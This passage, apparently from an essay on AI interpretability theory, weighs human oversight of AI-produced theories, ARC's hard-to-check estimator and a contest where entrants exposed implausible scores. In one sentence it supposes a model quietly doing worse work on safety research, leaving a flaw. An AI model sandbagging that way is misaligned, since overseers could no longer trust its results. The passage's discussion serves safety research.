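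Simon and colleagues give three replies to the claim that AI will understand itself before people do. The first is that theory is already useful. The second is that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. Results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues support the second reply for now, but better models could soon overturn it. The third is that safety requires some human oversight, which is easier with a theory that people can read. This reply would hold even if AI made every discovery, because a model that did worse work on safety research without disclosing it could produce a theory with a serious flaw that people would need to find.

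### What people would be able to check

People can check a theory they could not have discovered. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line. People would still need to judge whether the theorem states what they care about, and to test by experiment whether its assumptions hold in a real network.

ARC's approach would be harder to check in one respect, because ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible. People would have to judge the estimator by its past accuracy. For example, they could compare its estimates with the results of sampling for failures that happen once in 1,000 or 10,000 runs. They would then have to trust it for failures too rare to sample, and it might be wrong about deception in particular. The estimator also might not be able to verify the advice it received from the training record. ARC considers this acceptable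 if the process that produces the advice is accurate on average, so people would need good reasons to trust that process.

The contest gives a small example of successful checking. For much of the first phase, the top scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain. According to jamesrahenry, entrants measured the benchmark's noise, audited how it counted computing power and proved limits on the achievable accuracy. They concluded that the scores couldn't be genuine, and the organisers later removed the two entries responsible. The entrants didn't need to see how those entries worked, because they understood the problem well enough to know what an honest method could achieve.
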